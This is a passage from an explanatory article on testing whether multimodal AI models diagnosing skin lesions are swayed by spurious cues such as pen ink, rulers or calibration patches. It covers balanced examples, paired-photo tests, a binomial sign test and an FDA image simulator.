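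Varying the examples protects against accidental patterns. As calculated earlier, a cue that appears in half of all photographs has a 1 in 8 chance of perfectly separating two malignant from two benign examples. If the user asks five times with independently drawn examples and takes the majority answer, the chance that the cue separates them in at least three of the five prompts is only

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\left(\tfrac18\right)^k\left(\tfrac78\right)^{5-k}\approx 0.016
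$$

If nearly all the malignant photographs in the pool show ink, the user has to choose examples by hand so that ink is equally common in both classes. Balancing several cues at once soon takes many examples, since covering every combination of three cues with both diagnoses requires at least $2^4=16$. Balance may not be enough, because GPT-4o still called more lesions malignant on dark skin when the examples were balanced by skin tone.

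A user could also tell the model to ignore pen marks. This is easy to do, but it would be unwise to rely on it without testing whether ink still changes the model's answers.

### Testing with paired pictures

A clinic can test any of these steps by photographing the same lesions with and without the cue and comparing the model's answers. It should use the same camera, distance, light and prompt for both pictures. When software adds or removes the cue, the test also needs a control edit. Nauta and colleagues painted over random areas of skin to check that inpainting alone didn't change the scores much.

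With written answers, the clinic counts the lesions that change from "benign" to "malignant" when the cue is added, $b$, and those that change the other way, $c$. If the cue has no effect, random variation between replies should produce about as many changes in each direction. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

$$
p=2\,P\!\left(X\ge \max(b,c)\right),\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}\!\left(b+c,\tfrac12\right)
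$$

for $b\neq c$. Suppose ink changes 12 of 100 lesions to "malignant" and 3 to "benign". The net effect is 9 percentage points and $p$ is about 0.035, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the changes cancel out, the clinic should still compare their total with the number that change when it submits the same unmarked pictures twice. A cue could push some lesions up and others down.

A small test can miss a real effect. If none of 60 lesions change classification, the true rate of change could still be as high as 5%. The clinic should also include both benign and malignant lesions, because a patch that makes a model miss cancers may have no visible effect on how it classifies lesions it already calls benign.

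Simulated images avoid the small differences between two photographs. The simulator that Sizikova and colleagues built at the US Food and Drug Administration can add a calibration chart, the kind of colored patch that Nauta and colleagues pasted into their test images. Because the chart is part of the simulated scene, the same light falls on it and on the skin. The simulator takes about two minutes per image on one graphics card, so generating the published set of 48,642 images would take about 68 days, though many cards can share the work.

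The team used the images to train software that outlines lesions, not to test malignancy classifiers. The simulated lesions have no biopsy results, so a test on them can show that a score changes but not that a diagnosis becomes wrong. The simulator also imitates dermoscopic images and doesn't draw ink. A clinic testing an LMM that judges phone pictures would learn more by photographing each real lesion twice, with and without surgical pen marks.

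After adopting any remedy, a developer or clinic should repeat the test for cues the remedy didn't target. A model that no longer responds to ink may respond just as strongly to rulers, which the ink test alone would not reveal.
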